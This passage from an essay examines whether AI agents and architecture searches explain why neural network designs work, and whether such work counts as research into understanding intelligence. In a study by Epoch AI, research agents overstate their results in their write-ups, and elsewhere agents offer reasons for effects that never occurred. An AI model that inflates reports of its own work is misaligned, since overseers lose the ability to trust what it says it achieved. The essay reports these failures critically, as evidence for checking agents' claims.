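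The second pair agrees, but the first doesn't. GPT-4 identified the skip connections but got their position wrong. In the best cells, Wan and colleagues found that the skip connection runs from input to output. GPT-4's third principle is too vague to test without first deciding what counts as complex.

GPT-4's input included only good cells, so it couldn't show whether a pattern was rarer in bad ones. Some of the principles may also have come from GPT-4's training data, since researchers had been writing about NAS-Bench-201 since 2020. Giving the model 50 random cells and checking whether it writes the same list would help to show whether the principles came from the good cells or the training data.

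In LAPT's tests on TransNAS-Bench-101, GPT-4 took its principles from cells that were good at solving jigsaw puzzles, and LAPT used them on six other vision tasks. It beat ordinary evolution on all of them except autoencoding, the task on which Lopes and colleagues found that skip connections do better than convolutions. LAPT revises its principles during each search, but this apparently wasn't enough to correct them.

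A language model can also get better at designing networks without stating any principles. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, repeatedly retrained a model on its own most successful designs. Over 18 cycles, the average accuracy of its networks after one epoch of training rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Whatever the model learned is in its weights, so an improvement in an agent's designs is weak evidence that the reasons it gives for them are correct.

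### Architectures or settings

Agents may write about architecture while mostly adjusting training settings. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, checked for this in 10,469 experiments that Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed over 27 days. The task was to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Each design combined one of six pretrained networks, which convert video frames into features, with a smaller network that interprets the sequence. Li found that the choice of these two networks explained 94 per cent of the variance in performance and concluded that the agents were searching for architectures rather than mainly adjusting training settings.

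Like other variance shares, the figure depends on which designs are in the sample. It fell to 50 per cent when Li used equal numbers of experiments for each architecture. Most of the effect seems to come from the pretrained network. Among designs that used V-JEPA 2, the best pretrained network, the choice of the smaller network explained only 3.5 per cent of the variance. V-JEPA 2 was trained on video and its main rivals on still images, so its advantage may come from its training data rather than its structure. A variance share also measures how much a choice mattered, not how well the agents explored it.

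After 50 experiments, the agents' best design had an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random designs. But Li started counting the agents' experiments only after the last of several bug fixes. By then the agents had already seen the results of thousands of experiments, whereas the random search started with none.

For much of the campaign, those bugs made the software silently ignore the loss function that the agents had specified and average the features of all the frames when the agents had asked for a learned weighting. The agents went on reading results and proposing new settings until people found the errors. Because the software hadn't applied those two choices, any reason an agent gave in that period for their effects explained something that hadn't happened. Li estimates that silent errors of this kind affected almost 9,000 experiments, and recommends that future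 systems automatically check whether the software runs what the agent specified.

### Agents against classical tuners

A language model that reads the record of earlier experiments doesn't necessarily learn from it. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* using *autoresearch*, a program by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model. They gave each method 24 hours of training time, divided into five-minute runs, and repeated everything with three seeds. They measured error in bits per byte of text, and the original settings scored about 0.991.

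| Method | What it could change | Error | Runs that ran out of memory (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56 |
| LLAMBO with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 48 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the code | 0.9770 | 5 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17 |

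CMA-ES and TPE are classical tuners that keep a statistical model of which settings have worked. LLAMBO uses a language model to predict the scores instead. Although its prompts listed all earlier runs, including the failures, LLAMBO ran out of memory almost as often as random search. The Qwen agent avoided failures by barely changing the original settings. When Claude Opus 4.6 could rewrite the code, it nearly tied with TPE.

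The best method, Centaur, is a hybrid. CMA-ES proposes every configuration, and in 30 per cent of the runs a language model receives CMA-ES's internal statistics and may replace the proposal. In one such run, the language model shortened the attention windows, rounded two batch sizes to powers of two and raised a learning rate, and the result was the best so far. Ferreira and colleagues attribute these changes to knowledge of transformers and hardware that CMA-ES lacks. The explanation is sensible, but the model made all the changes at once, so the result doesn't show which helped. In that search, the language model accounted for 32 per cent of the runs and 25 per cent of the improvements.

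The share of runs given to the language model also matters. When Qwen3.5-27B controlled 80 per cent of them, Centaur did worse than CMA-ES alone. All these results come from one task and models from early 2026, so they may already understate what agents can do. They suggest a sensible division of labour, in which a statistical method keeps track of the evidence and a language model contributes background knowledge.

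### Agents' reports on their own research

Tuning has a clear score, but research often requires an agent to judge its own findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The paper's method has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew the method.

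An agent's written conclusions therefore need checking even when the agent ran the experiments itself. Epoch AI could measure the exaggeration because it had a known method to compare with, which a search for new architectures usually lacks.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, then had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question. The study covers only two cases, and the graders may have favoured their own approaches. Still, the result resembles architecture search, where a system can train a thousand networks without showing why the best one works.

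METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, from inside an AI company, about the speed of progress. METR had unusual access, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding as progress roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the increase probably due to AI doing research. If that is right, agents are now very useful for building better models, but the faster progress doesn't show whether their explanations of it are correct.

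### The price of checking a reason

Written reasons are easier to test than the record of a conventional search because they identify a component and its supposed effect. A program can remove that component and measure what changes. ASI-ARCH's 1,773 small experiments took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or 5.6 each. At that size, removing ten components one at a time from each of the five finalists, and training every version and the originals with three seeds, would take 165 runs and about 930 GPU-hours. That is less than a tenth of what the search had already used. Agents could also write the code for these ablations. In the cases covered so far, no human team has tested its own design choices this systematically, except perhaps RegNet's.

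However, a language model may be able to supply a reason for anything. One activation function from AlphaEvolve came with six reasons why it should generalise, but it did badly on images. An ablation can show that a reason credits the wrong component, but a component can also matter for a different reason from the one stated. Checking the mechanism takes a more specific experiment, such as the one in which Santurkar and colleagues added noise after batch normalization.

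A researcher could also test the Analyzer itself by giving it pairs of designs with their scores and secretly swapping the two scores in half the pairs. If its explanations of the swapped results are as confident and detailed as its explanations of the real ones, they depend on the scores and add little knowledge of the networks. If it flags the swapped scores as wrong more often than the real ones, it has information about the designs that the scores didn't provide.

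## Whether search research can be called research into understanding intelligence

Some people who worry about powerful AI want to learn how intelligence works without helping anyone build it sooner. When they choose a career or research to fund, a lot depends on how researchers label their work. "Research into the principles of neural network design" could describe both the noise experiment on batch normalization, which mainly showed that a popular explanation was wrong, and a search that returns a more accurate network and a diagram of its cells. A donor who trusted the label might fund faster progress while believing that the money went to understanding.

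"Understanding intelligence" is ambiguous. It can mean knowing what a trained network has learned, such as which units respond to curved surfaces. It can mean knowing why an architecture or a learning rate works well, which a search might reveal. Or it can mean knowing how a simple process such as evolution can produce intelligence.

Even a correct explanation of a design may have little to do with intelligence. Skip connections make the loss of a DARTS supernet fall faster, and Lion keeps a network's weights within a fixed range. These facts about training would hold even for a network that could only tell images of frogs from images of trucks.

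### Sutton, Clune and Olah

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that building researchers' own knowledge of a subject into a program works poorly in the long run. It helps at first and is satisfying to do, but progress later stalls, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses more computation for search and learning. Sutton allowed that the two approaches need not conflict, but noted that time spent on one is taken from the other.

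Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is about performance, so someone could accept all of it and still study the systems that search and learning produce. But it weakens one motive for studying them, because it implies that insight won't help build better systems for long. In the einspace search space, evolution did better on all seven tasks when it started from a hand-designed network. This is consistent with the essay, because Sutton expected built-in knowledge to help in the short term.

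Jeff Clune went further in a 2019 paper on AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs. He contrasted them with what he called the manual approach, in which researchers discover the parts of intelligence one by one and hope that someone will later fit them together. An AI-GA would learn to produce general AI by searching over architectures, learning algorithms and training environments, and people would study the resulting system afterward. Clune also saw scientific value in this approach, since it would be interesting to learn under what conditions a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, as evolution did on Earth. That is a real question about intelligence, but answering it this way requires building the system first.

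Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) that Olah, who led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, wanted researchers to stop trying many changes and keeping whatever scored well. He hoped they would first find out why their models work and then design the next ones deliberately. Olah compared the current practice to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has seen only such bridges may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, whereas someone who has seen an engineer analyse a bridge will notice when the analysis is missing.

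Hubinger objected to Olah that deliberate design would speed up AI. Olah agreed that it probably would, and thought the main question was whether it could beat automated methods such as architecture search. If it could, progress would speed up, but researchers would also understand what they were building. If it couldn't, neither would happen. Olah expected the benefit of understanding to outweigh the harm of faster progress.

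### The order of product and explanation

Liu and colleagues published the DARTS cells in 2018, and anyone could use them straight away. The explanations came later, from new experiments that the original search didn't need. Shu and colleagues explained in 2019 why such cells train quickly, Wang and colleagues explained in 2021 why the architecture weights are misleading, and Wan and colleagues reduced the good cells to two rules in 2022.

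Architecture search also doesn't measure whether anyone can explain why a design works. DARTS chooses a design by its validation loss, so two designs with the same loss rank equally, even if a person could explain only one of them. Xiangning Chen and colleagues preferred simple optimisers when they chose Lion, but they applied that preference themselves, after the search had found several candidates. A team with a deadline can therefore stop at a working network without explaining it, and the network's score in the search will be the same.

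This makes search a poor fit for anyone who wants understanding to come before building. The argument is about incentives, so the explanation of Lion doesn't refute it. People came to understand part of how Lion works only after the optimiser was in use.

The same gap between progress and understanding exists across the AI industry. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that better algorithms and data cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of several each year, and possibly by ten or more. As the title suggests, the sources of these gains are poorly understood.

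One reply is that a search's table of trials is data that scientists can study. Wan and colleagues provide good evidence for this, since they found their rules in networks that earlier searches had trained. Competitions can also supply data. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used one in which entrants train a language model of fixed size to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Every record-setting entry is fully documented, so the series of records shows how much time each round of improvements saved. In earlier experiments on algorithms from 2012 to 2023, Gundlach's team found that the savings from new algorithms grow as models use more computation.

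But the reply justifies calling the analysis science, not the search. Epidemiologists use hospital records, but a surgeon who fills them in isn't doing epidemiology. The reply also depends on someone publishing the search records. A speedrun competition's rules require this, but a company has commercial reasons to keep its failed trials private.

The other reply is that people who design networks by hand also build first and explain later, as they did with batch normalization and gated units. This is correct, so the argument counts against most performance-driven research, whether or not a program does the searching.

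Theory sometimes comes before the successful result, though. The μP rule for learning rates began with an analysis of one training step, and the successful large model came afterwards. Search can also start from theory. Lu and colleagues searched for a reinforcement-learning rule only among those that met the conditions of Mirror Learning, so the theory's guarantee applied to any rule they found.

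Agents that edit training code could in principle also work this way, diagnosing a problem before they fix it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents do this. They gave the agents ten research repositories, each with its own training algorithm, and four hours on one GPU to improve each algorithm. They then ran the edited code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.

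Chi and colleagues sorted the submissions by what they changed. Of the 263 that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like training budgets and hyperparameters without changing how the model learns. The other 122 changed things like the loss or the update rule, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first group. This comparison may overstate the benefit of algorithmic changes, because agents with more reasoning effort both made more of them and scored higher overall.

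Chi and colleagues describe a human scientist as someone who observes how training proceeds, identifies the mechanism that is failing and changes it. They found that few submissions did this, but the share that changed how the model learns rose from 8 to 64 per cent as reasoning effort increased. Still, rewriting a loss function isn't the same as knowing why the new one works, and the benchmark scores only the resulting model.

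### Whether the explanations are harmless

Supporting only the explanatory part of this research, and leaving the searches to others, would still help people who build networks, because they can use the explanations. RegNet's rules produced networks that were faster than EfficientNet, and random cells that obeyed Wan and colleagues' two rules did about as well as the best published ones. After Wang and colleagues worked out why DARTS chooses too many skip connections, they changed how it selects operations and got more accurate networks.

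A commenter on Hubinger's post described how research could speed up without making the best model any less mysterious. Suppose that theorists explain today's best models. Experimenters could then drop the options that don't matter, search the rest more efficiently, and find a better model that nobody understands. This is a problem for Olah's hope that faster progress and deeper understanding would arrive together, because deliberate design can improve search instead of beating it.

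In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes argued that understanding the weights of a particular trained model is very good for safety, while understanding why an architecture or hyperparameter is effective does a lot for capability and little for safety. On this view, explaining why searched architectures work helps safety less than understanding trained weights does, even if the explanations are good science.

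Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of knowledge to lead to the second. Most machine-learning experiments give a researcher one or two bits of feedback: whether the loss went up or down. Looking inside the network could give far more. In InceptionV1, an image network, the units that detect three-dimensional curvature are grouped together, which suggests adding units there to improve that ability. But Olah also noted that other people had gotten much better results by simply adding layers and trying a dozen other changes. At the time, he thought the gap was large enough that studying networks would help with safety well before it sped up progress.

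Olah had also asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about this work. Almost all said they wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. He thought providing such steps would greatly increase interest in the field, but would also be when the field began to help capability.

Rohin Shah defended understanding on broader grounds. He argued that people usually build useful things that do what they want by knowing how the parts work, so understanding AI better should most directly make AI better behaved. In his view, the worry that partial understanding might be enough to build a dangerous system but not to control it needs more assumptions. Shah's argument is strongest for knowledge of what a network will do. A rule that widths should increase linearly makes a network more accurate for the same computation, but it doesn't help anyone predict how that network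 will respond to an unusual input.

By 2026, AI companies were treating information about their research as valuable to rivals. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have commercial reasons to say this, and the redacted material may have included measurements as well as explanations. Even so, the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing how a developer makes progress is harmless.

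### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's recent record of its own progress illustrates the difference between a measurement and an explanation. In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the result using log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. If the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 40 per cent, its log-perplexity is about 0.92.

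Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for the company's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on code held back from training. He wrote that the varied techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from the "less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a huge amount of data. The table uses the levels listed in a Chinese summary of the post by 杨亮 (Yang Liang, 2026), *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, and the middle column converts them into typical probabilities.

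| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token (per cent) | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37 | Converse fluently |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40 | Reason effectively in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45 | Transform cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47 | Solve one long-standing mathematical problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 | Unknown |

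In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under a year at the new one.

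Part of the bend may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, that OpenAI tested on only a small amount of held-back data, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how models divide text into tokens. The loss is an average per token, so if a model's total loss on a passage is 90, its log-perplexity is 0.75 when the passage has 120 tokens and 1.0 when it has 90. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produced fewer tokens, the switch would have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the later acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, and the abilities that appeared in 2026 make it unlikely that measurement explains all of it.

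Anthropic has since released its own record. The curve in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) also falls over time.

OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka would still like to see it plotted against the amount of training computation. Without that plot, a reader can't tell how much of the faster drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

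The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for the drop in loss. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, in about March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research all at once and use computing power that had been waiting. This fits the timing, and gw criticised METR's analysis for leaving it out. The explanation can be tested, because if a backlog caused the drop, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used the backlog up.

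According to Yang's summary, Pachocki says that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, and that a rush of basic advances could follow as early as 2027. If such contributions explain much of the drop, the fast rate should continue or increase. The two explanations are compatible, and a single curve isn't enough to determine how much of the drop each accounts for.

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better methods matter a great deal. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, each used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer. McCandlish was arguing that people overestimate the computation involved. His reported statement doesn't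 identify the methods that made up for the smaller amount of computation.

A better answer would take experiments like the one Patel and Han (2026) ran on older, public methods in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their effects accounted for 88 per cent of the variance in scores.

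This is an intervention test, because Patel and Han varied the data and the recipe separately, each time holding the other fixed. They warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that many new recipes helped mainly by making larger training runs possible. The experiment also doesn't explain why models learn more from better-filtered text. Even so, it reveals more than the loss curve, and it was possible only because the recipes and data were public. It can also help developers decide where to spend research money.

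The loss passes part of the prediction test. Kaplan writes that the loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But strength is a general quantity, and the blank in the last row of the table reflects a real gap. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Pachocki also proposed using the measurement in a way that would make understanding a requirement. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he suggests that developers agree on a level of loss and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. But the milestone concerns what trained models do, so knowing why a training method lowers the loss wouldn't count towards it.

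Zach Stein-Perlman objected in a comment that limits on trained models still let algorithmic progress accumulate. If he is right, explanations of why designs work could have their largest effect just after a pause, when developers apply everything they learned during it.

### Signs for classifying a project

An outsider can observe what a project optimises, what it publishes, which of the four tests it runs on its explanations, and who can use the result. The outsider can learn more about the project from these facts than from its label.

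A search optimises a score, and its result is usually worth publishing only if the score is good. One test of whether such work is research into understanding is therefore whether anyone would publish it if no network got better. Hooker and Vinay's study of branching rules passes this test, since it was published even though its programs were slower than some already in print. Reporting only the winning design and its error rate does little to explain why the design works. A full table of trials, including the failures, helps much more, and an experiment that could have shown the stated reason to be wrong helps most.

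| Work | What it optimises | What it publishes | Tests of an explanation | Who can use it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS search | Validation loss | Two cells and their error rates | None | Builders of image networks |
| RegNet | Errors of a whole population | Design rules and error distributions | Prediction, transfer, intervention | Builders, and later searches |
| Noise experiment on batch normalization | Nothing | Evidence against the usual explanation | Intervention | Researchers who study training |
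| Proof about Lion | Nothing | A theorem and checks of it | Prediction, intervention, mechanism | People who tune Lion |
| Patel and Han | Nothing | Shares of past progress | Intervention | Developers planning their spending |
| OpenAI's loss record | Pretraining loss | Loss by date | None of a cause | Rivals, forecasters and regulators |

A single project can include both building and explanation, so it is better to classify the parts than the whole. Real and colleagues ran AutoML-Zero to find learning algorithms, then ran it again under altered conditions, with controls, to explain why certain techniques appear. The share of a project's computing budget spent on explanatory experiments is a fairly good guide to its priorities, and funders can ask for it in advance.

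By these signs, running a search counts as building. Analysing its trials can be research into why designs work if the analysis includes tests that the explanation could fail. To count as research into understanding intelligence, either one would have to go beyond how a network trains and study what it has learned and how it uses it. None of the work in the table does this.

The last column needs a separate judgement, because good science can also be useful to builders. RegNet is among the strongest entries in the table on the tests, and builders could use its rules as soon as they were published. The noise experiment comes closest to what the cautious donor wants, but even that result was useful to designers, because it showed that a normalisation method can work without keeping layer inputs stable.
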